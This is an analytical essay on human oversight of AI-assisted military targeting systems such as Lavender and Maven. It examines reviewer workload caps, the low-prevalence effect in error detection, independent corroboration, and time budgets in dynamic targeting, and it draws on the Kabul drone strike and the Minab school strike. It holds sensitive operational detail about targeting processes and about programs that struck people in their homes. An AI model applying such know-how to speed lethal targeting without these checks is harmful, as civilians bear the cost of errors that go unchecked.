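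Hart's results suggest that a low cap would not guarantee alert reviewers. A force could comply with a cap of 20 targets per shift while keeping a reviewer at a screen for 12 hours, mostly waiting. It would also need to limit the length of a shift, and probably the time between breaks.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People searching for something are more likely to miss it if it seldom appears. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search images for targets in a task similar to airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

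For a reviewer, the rare item is a mistake by the software. If the software is right nine times in ten, as the reported figure for Lavender suggests, only one file in ten contains a mistake, and the reviewer gets used to approving. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 nominations, reviewed for ten minutes each, if reviewers missed false nominations at the same rates as the volunteers missed the items they were looking for.

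| Software is right | False nominations | Share missed | Wrongly approved | Caught | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 500 | 7% | 35 | 465 | 22 minutes |
| 90% of the time | 100 | 16% | 16 | 84 | 2 hours |
| 99% of the time | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 | 24 hours |

Better software reduces the number of wrong approvals, even though reviewers become worse at finding its errors. But it also makes review look wasteful. A commander who sees reviewers catch one error in 24 hours of work may want to move them elsewhere, even though that error could have led to a strike on a house with a family inside.

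Reviewers could miss a much larger share of false nominations than the table shows. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the items they are searching for when those items appear in a tenth of images or fewer. At that rate, reviewers would wrongly approve 40 of the 100 false nominations in the middle row. All these experiments used items that people could see if they looked in the right place, but a false nomination based on phone records may contain nothing visibly wrong.

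There is also evidence that one in ten is not rare enough to make people miss much. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. These frequencies were for each kind of item, which matters for targeting because software that is wrong in a tenth of cases may make dozens of different mistakes. If it labels an ambulance as a rocket launcher once in 1,000 nominations, reviewers may catch its common errors and still miss that one.

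Training does not remove the problem. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found the effect among expert mammographers in clinical practice, where cancers are rare. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that people have little voluntary control over this part of their behaviour, so telling reviewers to be careful probably won't help much either.

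The best reason to think a cap could help, even though it leaves the proportion of false nominations unchanged, comes from *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026). Sixty people looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in a tenth of the displays for some participants and half for the others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering explained most of the difference in how often the two groups missed the T, though Dewis and colleagues think rarity probably also has some direct effect.

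If wandering attention is the main cause, shorter and more varied review periods should help, and a cap could provide them. Nobody has tested whether a cap helps in this way. The participants were looking for letters on their home computers, and a reviewer's mind may wander less when lives depend on the answer.

Slowing people down has a worse record. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list a compulsory delay before responding among the remedies that failed in earlier experiments. This makes it doubtful that a minimum review time alone would stop reviewers from missing rare errors. But some misses seem to come from habit. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people who have answered "nothing there" many times in a row may press the same key again before they have finished looking. A short period in which reviewers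 could withdraw an approval might help those who had pressed "approve" by reflex.

Becker and colleagues had more success when they planted known targets among the real ones. In their first experiment, they added 50 displays with planted targets to 250 ordinary displays and told participants after each of the 50 whether they had been right. Participants found more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays, with hardly any increase in false alarms. The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones.

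A force could likewise plant nominations it knows to be false, if the system made it impossible for an approved one to reach a weapon. At the same ratio of one planted file to five real ones, the staffing example would need 286 reviewers instead of 238. The force would also learn how many errors each reviewer catches, which would be hard to learn from real strikes. Having two people screen every case may work just as well. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. But double reading doubles the work, and Becker and colleagues describe the evidence for it as mixed.

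### What the cap should count

A cap should count rejections as well as approvals, because rejecting a nomination may take just as much work. It should also cover each person's reviews across all programs, so that an analyst who reaches the limit on one system's nominations can't start on another's.

Counting every nomination equally, regardless of difficulty, gives reviewers a reason to choose the easy ones and leave the hard ones to the next reviewer. Difficulty can be spread unevenly across cases. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, eight pathologists made 920 AI-assisted reviews of 115 cases and missed a diagnosis 35 times. The AI-induced mistakes were concentrated in six cases, all of which the AI had given low confidence scores.

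The cap could instead be a budget of minutes. At 70% utilisation, an eight-hour shift contains 336 minutes of review. If a nominated person takes 30 minutes and a building 15, a reviewer could decide on 11 people, 22 buildings or a mix in one shift. This is fairer than a simple count, but it works badly for targets that are quick to review. If a howitzer in open country takes one minute, the budget would allow 336 of them, and a reviewer who had approved 300 in a row would struggle to notice if the next one were a tractor. A budget of minutes therefore also needs a limit on the number of decisions.

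Linked targets are harder to count. Software might nominate ten launchers in one field, or twelve people because they all telephoned the same man. Counting each target as a separate review would make the reviewer reread the same evidence and use up the cap for little benefit. If the whole group counted as one review, planners would have a reason to combine targets into larger groups, and the count would understate the danger, because a mistake in the shared evidence affects every target in the group. For example, one unit assessed about 50 buildings in northern Gaza from phone data. Had they counted as a single review, one bad estimate could have led a reviewer to approve them all at once.

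A reasonable compromise would be to count the shared evidence once, as a difficult case, and then count each person or building separately for the checks that apply only to it. For the 12 contacts, the reviewer would first establish whether the man they telephoned was a militant, then do 12 shorter reviews to find out who each contact was and why they had called.

### More reviewers, less skill

One objection to a cap is that a force can comply by adding reviewers who are not very good at the work. Commanders who need 238 reviewers within a month will probably have to take some from other jobs. The Washington Post reported that poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions, so this concern is realistic.

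Medical research suggests that the loss could be large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced ones. When it was correct, both groups scored around 80%, so a supervisor who checked only those cases would have had little reason to worry about the inexperienced radiologists. In the pathology study, non-specialists also tended to make more serious errors than specialists when the AI misled them.

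A force that adds inexperienced reviewers could quadruple the time spent on each target and still catch fewer errors. Suppose it has 60 experienced reviewers, working at 70% utilisation, and must handle 1,000 nominations an hour. They could give each nomination about two and a half minutes. Adding 178 beginners would raise that to ten minutes, but beginners would then do three-quarters of the reviews. If both groups resisted the software's errors as often as the radiologists did, the larger team would catch about 26 of every 100 false nominations, compared with 45 or 46 for the experts alone. This comparison is unfair to the larger team because it assumes that the experts would do equally well in a quarter of the time and that the beginners would gain nothing from the extra minutes. No experiment has measured this trade-off between experience and time.

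The objection is weaker where reviewers can learn the task quickly. The French aircrew who practised for 45 minutes with feedback cut their error rate by nearly half, although they were checking a target's location, not whether a man was a fighter. Beginners could, for example, check locations against a list of hospitals while experienced analysts review nominations of people.

A force could also set each reviewer's cap by tested ability. A new reviewer might start with five buildings a shift and move up to 22 after catching enough planted errors. Untested recruits would then add little to the number of targets the force was allowed to approve, so commanders would have a reason to train them first.

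## Independent corroboration: what counts as a second source

A reviewer with plenty of time and few targets can still approve a false nomination if everything in the file comes from the data that misled the software. An independent corroboration rule is meant to prevent this, and its hardest requirement to meet is that the second source should not share the software's errors. For example, if five reports in a file all come from one mistaken record, a sixth report from that record adds no corroboration.

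### Shared errors

Here, two sources are independent if the second is no more likely to be wrong about a target when the first is wrong. Suppose a phone-analysis program used to check Lavender wrongly marks one in 100 of all civilians as fighters. It might wrongly mark 85 in 100 of the civilians whom Lavender also marks wrongly, because something in their phone records resembles a fighter's. The reviewer sees only people whom Lavender has already nominated, so the error rate that matters is 85% rather than 1%.

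Independence also depends on which claim is in doubt. A nomination of a person combines several claims: that he is the man in the file, that he belongs to an armed group, and that he is now in a particular house. The Washington Post's investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, describes Israeli soldiers using facial recognition to compare photographs of people in their homes with images in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had corroborated these people's status as active members. Because the photographs were good evidence of identity but no evidence of membership, a rule requiring "a second source" without specifying the claim would have accepted them.

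| Second check | Errors it can catch | Errors it will probably miss | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person reads the same data | A tractor labelled as a launcher in a clear photograph | Data that is old or misleading | Low |
| Another model analyses the same data | A fault peculiar to the first model | Bad data, and faults that both models learned in training | Low |
| Another sensor observes the same object | Shadows, cloud or camouflage that affected one sensor | A good decoy, or civilians inside a real military lorry | Medium |
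| A human source reports | A wrong belief about who someone is or how people use a building | Lies, grudges, rumours and old knowledge | Medium to high |
| Someone takes a fresh look at the place | Changes since the earlier data | Anything invisible, such as membership of a group | High for buildings, low for membership |

A human reviewer's second reading of the same data has some value when the data are images. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) cites research in which AI systems made perceptual mistakes that people would easily avoid. People don't have this advantage when they review a list of 40 phone contacts.

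A second model is a weaker check than it seems, because developers often train models on similar material. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The figure comes from language models answering questions, so it is weak evidence about image recognition, but it is a reason to measure whether two models make different mistakes before counting them as two sources.

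RUSI's analyst recommended corroborating an identification with a different kind of intelligence, either phone signals or human sources, unless the software is almost certain, and preferably even then. This is a sensible default, but an informant who last visited a building in 2013 may be a worse source on its current use than a photograph taken yesterday.

### Circular reporting

Circular reporting happens when one piece of information reaches an analyst by several routes and looks like several pieces. For example, an informant tells one agency that a house holds weapons. That agency tells an ally, the ally repeats the claim in its own report, and the first agency treats the report as confirmation.

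A count of reports can mislead even without circular reporting. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence circulated almost 100 reports about mobile biological weapons laboratories from a single defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented the story. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that four human sources supported the claim. Curveball was one of them. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found in 2005 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled another of the four a fabricator before Powell spoke.

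AI decision-support systems could make circular reporting worse. Suppose Lavender gives a man a high score because of his phone contacts, and an analyst then writes a report calling him a probable fighter. Since Israeli reports to senior commanders did not show where findings came from, a later reader could mistake the report for human intelligence and cite it in support of the score. If the report also entered a database that the software searches, the man's score could rise further, along with the scores of people who share a WhatsApp group with him. No published account shows that this has happened, but staff would struggle to notice if it did.

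Reviewers can avoid counting one source twice by tracing each item to who or what made the observation, and when. Agencies often disguise their informants, so two reports may each cite only "a reliable source", and the reviewer can't tell whether it is the same one. A code that showed when two reports shared an origin would solve this without revealing a name.

### What a second source is worth

The value of a confirmation depends on how much more often the source confirms true targets than false ones:

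odds after = odds before × (share of true targets confirmed ÷ share of false targets confirmed)

Suppose the software's nominations are right 90% of the time, as reported for Lavender, which gives odds of nine to one. Suppose also that a second source confirms 90% of true targets and 20% of false ones (these rates are invented). Its confirmation multiplies the odds by 4.5, to 40.5 to one, and raises the chance that the nomination is right from 90% to 97.6%.

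Now suppose the second source draws on the same phone data as the software. It still confirms 90% of true targets but also confirms 85% of false ones, because the same misleading records produce both errors. The odds that a confirmed target is true rise only to about 9.5 to one, a probability of 90.5%. The table shows the effect on 1,000 nominations, of which 900 are true and 100 false.

| Rule for approval | True targets approved | True targets lost | False targets approved | Approvals that are right |
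|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second source | 900 | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| One independent source must confirm | 810 | 90 | 20 | 97.6% |
| One source using the same phone data must confirm | 810 | 90 | 85 | 90.5% |
| Two independent sources must both confirm | 729 | 171 | 4 | 99.5% |
| Any one of five independent sources may confirm | 900 | 0 | 67 | 93% |

If the force requires one confirmation, it loses 90 true targets whichever source it uses. Confirmation from the independent source prevents 80 wrong approvals, compared with only 15 for the phone data. A commander who saw the phone-data result might conclude that corroboration wastes good targets, when the fault was in the choice of source.

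Some of the lost targets, such as a warehouse that nobody can confirm today, may be confirmable next week, but an unconfirmed launcher may fire in the meantime. Requiring a second confirmation would remove another 16 false targets, but also 81 more true ones. That is much easier to justify for a family house than for a gun in an open field.

The most serious loophole is that analysts can keep checking sources until one confirms the target. An analyst who needs one confirmation and may try five sources will find one for two-thirds of the false targets, even if all five sources are independent. The rule should therefore specify in advance which source to consult, or require analysts to record every source they tried and explain why any of them failed to confirm the target.

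The result also depends on how accurate the software is. If only half its nominations are right, confirmation by the independent source raises the chance that a nomination is right to 82%, so almost one approval in five is still wrong. Amoroso and colleagues observe that it is hard to predict what a system will do in a particular case from statistics about its accuracy. A force therefore cannot replace checks on individual targets with one good test result.

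### Israeli and American requirements

Before the war in Gaza, Israeli analysts had to confirm each finding for the target bank with at least two independent sources and keep updating the information, three people told The Washington Post. This process was close to the corroboration rule considered here, but it was slow. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said analysts could produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza before they had the Gospel software, which generated 100 a day. At two sources per target, the analysts' work would have grown from 100 confirmations a year to 200 a day.

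The separate requirement of two pieces of human-derived intelligence for Lavender's predictions fell to one and at times to none. One person told the newspaper that halving the work was acceptable in wartime, and that the problem was that "then they sometimes cut all the work". But if each piece was as good as the independent source in the table, each cut would have multiplied wrong approvals by five, from 4 per 1,000 nominations with two pieces to 20 with one and 100 with none.

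Even the original requirement may have been weaker than it sounds, because two pieces of human-derived intelligence could come from one informant, or from Hamas files that had already raised the man's score. The New York Times reported in the same month, December 2024, that the Israeli military used up much of its vetted target list within days and sometimes struck people hours after last locating them. If so, the military had become less strict about how recent its information was, as well as about the number of sources.

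The IDF's published procedure does not set a required number of sources. Analysts must examine suggestions "independently", which describes how they work rather than where the evidence comes from, and they need sources beyond the software's own only "to the extent additional sources are relevant". They also may not rely solely on a suggestion from the Gospel or on a person's presence in Lavender. That would rule out cases with no corroboration at all, but an analyst could arguably comply by rereading the phone records that produced the score. The IDF says these tools generate no intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise reach, so a score and the records behind it are a single source.

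American practice has relied more on a standard of confidence than on a required number of sources. Rules of engagement in Iraq and Afghanistan required positive identification, defined as reasonable certainty that a proposed target was a legitimate military target, but set no minimum number of sources for reaching that certainty. For planned targets, US doctrine also provides for target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. Vetting is optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

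A rule that requires a set number of sources is easy to check, but reviewers can meet it with sources that repeat the same information. Requiring a level of certainty instead lets reviewers give weak evidence little weight, though they can become certain for bad reasons.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

In August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the city. The strike killed 10 civilians, seven of them children (Crootof, 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*). The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The case shows how a long series of observations can fail to provide a second source, though there is no public sign that AI nominated the car.

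American forces had intelligence that Islamic State might use a white Corolla in another attack. They saw one near a building they associated with the group and followed it by drone for about eight hours. They watched men load containers of water, which they mistook for explosives. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the operation, combined with poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes.

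The eight hours of video were weaker corroboration than their length suggests, because aid workers and bombers both load heavy containers into cars. If they were equally likely to do so, the ratio in the formula would be 1 and the sight should have left the odds unchanged, but the team saw it as a further sign of an attack. Better evidence was available in principle. One of the places Ahmadi visited was the aid organisation's office, and finding out who worked there might have exposed the mistake.

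Said recommended measures against confirmation bias, including somebody whose job is to challenge the strike team's interpretation. A corroboration rule could go further and have an analyst who hasn't heard the original tip describe what the video shows. That would not make the video a new source, but at least one person would interpret it without being influenced by the tip. The drone had filmed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, and Said thought a viewer who wasn't looking for this could easily miss it in real time.

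### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Other counts are somewhat higher.

The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October, so its findings are known only through leaks and partial statements. An official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that an independent team gave its findings to US Central Command in April, and that Central Command then wanted to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of potential missteps. In May, its commander said the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation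 Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

Most accounts agree on the main cause. The preliminary inquiry found that the United States was at fault and might have used outdated targeting data (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The UN mission published its conclusions in September. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission rejected the explanation that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident, and concluded that American forces had recklessly targeted the building without verifying what it was. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

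AI seems to have passed the error on rather than created it. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, that Maven then recommended it for attack, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. In March, officials had told The New York Times (2026) that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Both accounts can be true, because people failed to correct the record and the software then turned it into a recommendation that looked like fresh analysis. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, but that is his personal assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

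Other evidence had existed for years. A wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and the school had its own entrances by early 2016, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Google Earth showed an outdoor play area. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes an image from 1 December 2025 that shows people in front of the building. The Decoder reports that an American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. According to Sgourdou (2026) of HuffPost Greece, CNN later reported that military personnel had ignored warnings about old data in the database.

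Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. These checks had little independence, and although more people looked at the site, its label did not change. A longer minimum review time would have made little difference if reviewers had spent it on the same record.

A new photograph alone might not have been enough either. The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, so it probably already showed the wall. But when a building is marked as naval property, the wall around it looks naval too. Reviewers had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared current photographs with older ones, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The best second source would have been one that identified the building without the military label, such as a public map, a list of schools or an analyst who had not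 seen the nomination.

Central Command has since moved partly in this direction. It has added more open-source intelligence and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets, and Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. These changes would plausibly have caught the Minab error. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database, so a false label can return in the next list drawn from it. The changes also give the software more of the evidence a reviewer might have used to check it.

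### When the software uses every source

Systems such as Maven, which the Arms Control Association describes as a data-fusion program, are designed to combine data. Israel's intelligence services likewise built a single repository, "the pool", for all military intelligence. If the software searches everything a force knows, a strict corroboration rule may be impossible to satisfy.

A force could address this by withholding one source from the software and giving it only to reviewers. It might withhold informants' reports from software that nominates people, or public maps from software that nominates buildings. The software would then make more mistakes. In the earlier example, software that used the independent source perfectly would nominate 830 targets, 97.6% of them real. Without that source, it would nominate 1,000, and reviewers would have to reject the other 170 themselves, leaving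 the same final list.

The argument for holding a source back from the software is that nobody should assume the software combines evidence perfectly. If it did, holding a source back would only add work. But a program may give an old database label more weight than a recent photograph, and a reviewer who sees only the final score can't tell. Checking the held-back source separately lets the reviewer see the disagreement.

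Holding a source back also lets the force monitor the software's accuracy. If the source confirms 90% of true targets and 20% of false ones, it should confirm 83% of all nominations when the software is right 90% of the time. If that share fell to 76%, the force could infer that the software was right only 80% of the time. This would be useful when the truth about a target rarely emerges after a strike, but the force would first have to measure the source's confirmation rates on cases with known answers.

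Evidence collected after the nomination can also serve as a second source, because the software could not have used it. An analyst can order a new image of a building even if Maven has every old one. The force must keep the new image out of the software until the reviewer has reached a judgement. Otherwise the reviewer will see a revised score first, and people tend to move towards a machine's answer when they see it early. A new image also won't help if it shows only what the old data showed, as the eight hours of video in Kabul did.

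### When second sources are scarce

The other practical objection is that fast wars leave too few sources to corroborate every target. The United States struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours against Iran, which according to CSIS was ten times what had been possible before Maven. No force has enough drones for a separate pass over each of 1,000 sites in a day, and some moving targets will disappear before any second source is available.

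This objection is weakest for fixed sites. The school in Minab had been there for at least ten years, and planners could have checked it before the war began. Some second sources also take almost none of analysts' time. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. That would find some schools and hospitals, but it would not prove that a building was military.

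A shortage of people to examine intelligence probably explains what happened in Gaza better than a shortage of intelligence does. RUSI's analyst thought that Israel's intelligence there was as close to perfect as modern combat allows. A workload cap or a larger staff would address the shortage of people, while requiring fewer sources only hides it.

A force could also reserve the strictest requirement for the nominations where mistakes are most likely to kill civilians. A howitzer in open country might need one recent image. A building might need an image and a check of its current use, and a person identified from phone records might need a source unrelated to phones.

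That last requirement would often be impossible to meet. In a district with no informants, a force cannot tell from photographs whether a man who often changes phones belongs to an armed group, so the rule would prevent it from attacking him on that basis. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires a force to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Commanders will object that nine in ten of the people they spare may be fighters, but a one-in-ten chance of killing the wrong man, with no way to check, is still considerable doubt.

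## Whether the limits can hold in dynamic targeting

The main military objection to the limits concerns targets that do not stay put. It has four steps:

1. Some lawful targets disappear within minutes.
2. A minimum review time or a required second source would let some of them escape.
3. When they escape, people die whom a strike would have saved.
4. Therefore no fixed limit is acceptable.

Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, writing at the US Army War College, make a good case in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* that more targeting will be dynamic. They expect a war between large armies to produce thousands of targets a day, many of them vehicles. Planners locate targets for deliberate attacks 24 to 96 hours ahead, and many vehicles will move before the attack.

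But a force can set different limits for different targets, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The strength of the objection depends on how much time fleeting targets leave for review and how many nominated targets are fleeting.

### Three time budgets

Suppose software detects a mobile rocket launcher that will drive into a tunnel in 15 minutes. In that time, staff must determine its position and type, estimate the harm to civilians and obtain a commander's approval, and a missile must then reach it. The reviewer has whatever time remains to check the nomination against other evidence. The table uses invented times to compare the launcher with a lorry that stays in view for two hours and a building that planners intend to attack the next day.

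| | Launcher | Lorry | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 24 hours |
| Locating and identifying it | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Estimating harm to civilians | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Commander's approval | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Flight to the target | 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| Left for review | 3 minutes | 70 minutes | 20.5 hours |

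A reviewer with three minutes to assess the launcher could meet a one-minute minimum for military equipment in open country, but with a ten-minute minimum the chance to strike would pass before the review ended. There is time for an hour's review of the lorry, and for both an hour's review and a new photograph of the building.

The time the weapon takes to arrive matters more here than the length of the review. If the missile needed more than eight minutes, the launcher would escape even without a review. If a drone overhead could hit the launcher within a minute, the reviewer would have seven minutes instead of three.

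Staff can also do some steps at the same time. If a colleague estimates the harm to civilians while the reviewer checks the nomination, the reviewer gains two minutes. Review could continue during the missile's flight if the crew can still divert it, but a rule that counted those minutes toward the minimum would allow approval before the review was finished.

The software may save at least as much time as the review takes. If an analyst watching the same video would have taken four minutes longer to notice the launcher, a force that spends three minutes reviewing the nomination still attacks a minute sooner than it would have without the software.

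Queues are a more serious problem. Lowrance and colleagues warn that satellites and software could produce thousands of possible targets in a short time, all waiting for an analyst. If a single reviewer spends three minutes on each file and is busy 70% of the time, the average wait is seven minutes, which is too long in the launcher case. To cut the average wait to 20 seconds, the reviewer would have to be idle 90% of the time. A shared team that takes urgent files first could keep waits short with less idle time.

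A workload cap helps keep reviewers available, but it could also prevent an urgent review. A reviewer who reached the cap at noon could not assess a launcher that appeared five minutes later. A force would need to reserve part of each shift's allowance for such cases.

Corroboration can be quick if the force has arranged it beforehand. Radar that traces a rocket back to its launch point is independent of the photograph and can locate that point within seconds, but only after the launcher has fired. For a launcher that has not fired, the reviewer may have to rely on a different sensor that is already overhead. If the reviewer runs out of time and the launcher escapes, the force may find it again. But the launcher may have fired on a town by then, so the claim that escapes can lead to deaths is sometimes true.

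### Urgent targets and chosen speed

A target is urgent in the sense relevant to the objection if waiting would let it escape or do harm, and if the force striking it did not create the deadline. An incoming missile clearly qualifies, since it leaves only seconds to respond. Enemy forces firing on friendly troops usually qualify too, and waiting endangers people the commander knows. Those troops can also report where the shots are coming from, which may not be in the software's data. A moving launcher is urgent if it is about to fire or vanish, but much less so if a drone can follow it safely for an hour.

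A minimum review time is easier to keep when the target has gone home to sleep, because he will probably stay for hours. An hour's review would fit into the night and leave time to check whether he was there and who else was. *The 'Need' for Speed* (Bo and Dorsey, 2024) discusses +972's reporting on "Where's Daddy?", an Israeli program that tracked people on the Lavender list so that the army could attack once they had entered their family homes. One officer said the army bombed people at home "as a first option" because it was easier. According to the reporting, the army relied on automated location data without a person verifying that the target was present.

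Reviewers seem to have hurried because the list was so long. Another officer, speaking of junior targets, said that 36,000 more were always waiting. Giving each of them an hour's review would take about 320 people one month if they spent 70% of their working time on reviews. That is roughly the number of soldiers who staffed the Israeli "target factory" early in the war.

The opening of the war with Iran is a harder case. The United States had a real reason to hit many targets within hours, because commanders and missile crews could scatter after the first explosions. But the United States and Israel chose when to attack, so staff could have reviewed fixed sites beforehand. Some of the 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours were probably launchers that nobody could have located a week earlier, but the published totals do not show how many.

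Most of the cases that have caused the most concern were not urgent in this sense. The school in Minab and the buildings in northern Gaza that one unit assessed from phone data were fixed sites, although people inside the Gaza buildings might have left.

### Slowing down in Afghanistan

Truly urgent strikes may need checks more than others do, because hurried attacks have a worse record of harming civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Troops in Contact* (2008) found that planned air strikes on suspected Taliban targets in Afghanistan rarely harmed civilians, and it recorded only one case in 2006 and one in 2007. The strikes that killed many civilians were almost always rapid responses, often in support of ground troops under attack.

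Lack of time may be only part of the reason. Some of these strikes hit villages that insurgents had retreated into, and planners with more choice could have avoided attacking there. But a similar concern arose in a more conventional war, the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper by Larry Lewis for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, cites an independent assessment of the invasion, according to which planned attacks were relatively effective at limiting civilian casualties and the main concern was time-sensitive strikes on Iraqi leaders in cities.

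Commanders in Afghanistan issued several orders, called tactical directives, to reduce the harm. Lewis judged that those of 2007 and 2008 had not prevented further high-profile incidents. Human Rights Watch (2008), however, credited operational changes with lowering the rate of civilian casualties after a peak in July 2007. An incident in Bala Balouk in May 2009 prompted a more determined effort. General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led force, told leaders in a directive that July to limit air strikes on houses, except when troops had no other way to defend themselves.

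American training also began to stress "tactical patience", which means holding fire to learn more when it is safe to do so. Lewis found that misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. It often happened when troops believed they were acting in self-defence, for example when they mistook people digging beside a road for a threat. With a better lens and a little more time, they might see that a man was holding a long-handled tool.

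Lewis reported that civilian casualties caused by the NATO-led force fell after mid-2009, and that the air strikes that still harmed civilians harmed fewer on average. The available data showed "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness" and no apparent increase in casualties among friendly forces. This is direct evidence against the assumption that restraint necessarily leads to more soldiers' deaths.

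It is weaker evidence for a minimum review time, because the force changed its orders, training and equipment together, and nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from waiting. Reliable counts of civilian casualties also began only in 2009, which makes comparisons with earlier years doubtful. Lewis found that orders worked better when they addressed the actual causes of harm, and that some had accidentally removed non-lethal options.

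Other research is more mixed. Lewis and Sarah Sewall of Harvard wrote the Joint Civilian Casualty Study for the military in 2010. According to Type Investigations (2013), that study and later interviews suggested that the directives were "less than ideally effective". Shortland's *Recounting the Dead* examined incidents from 2010 to 2013 and found that civilian casualties caused by the NATO-led force fell overall, but that the change differed between air power and ground operations.

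The ability to wait does not guarantee accuracy either. Drone crews can watch a place for hours, but Common Dreams (2013) describes a later study in which Lewis found that drone strikes in Afghanistan had harmed civilians at a much higher rate than the Obama administration had suggested.

### Whether restraint endangered troops

Many soldiers disagreed with Lewis about the risk. Time's *McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks, Study Says* reported their complaints that the 2009 restrictions had emboldened the Taliban and put American troops in greater danger. These complaints deserve some weight, because an average can hide cases in which a patrol needed an air strike and did not get one.

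Time contrasted them with *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010). The paper compared Afghan districts with similar past trends in violence and found that insurgent violence rose after international forces had killed or wounded civilians there. The increase lasted for up to six months, which is consistent with people joining the insurgents to take revenge. The size of the increase is unclear because the paper gives two figures for the six weeks after a typical incident that harmed civilians in an average-sized district. The abstract gives one extra violent incident, while the introduction gives six.

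The study measured the consequences of civilian casualties, so it doesn't directly support Time's headline, which says McChrystal's rules reduced attacks. It does suggest that a hurried strike can save some soldiers but endanger others a month later. Condra and colleagues found no similar long-run effect in Iraq, so a force can't count on avoiding civilian casualties to reduce later attacks in every war.

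Open Society Foundations' *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm*, based on interviews with more than 60 experts, concludes that no empirical evidence supports the claim that protecting civilians put US forces at great risk. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that the risk was small, especially since records of strikes that commanders refused are hard to find. But people who say that limits get soldiers killed should have more evidence than complaints.

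It is uncertain how far this experience applies to a war between large armies. In Afghanistan, insurgents dressed like civilians and the force wanted public support. A column of tanks is easier to identify, and a force that waits to attack it may come under fire. The evidence is therefore most relevant to nominations of people and buildings, which are also the nominations most likely to be wrong about civilians.

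### An enemy without limits

Armies value speed partly because they expect their enemies to be fast. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes a 2025 British trial in Estonia of ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system. Its backers presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and so double the army's lethality. If the other side adopts such a system without review, a force that waits for review could lose guns and crews before it fires.

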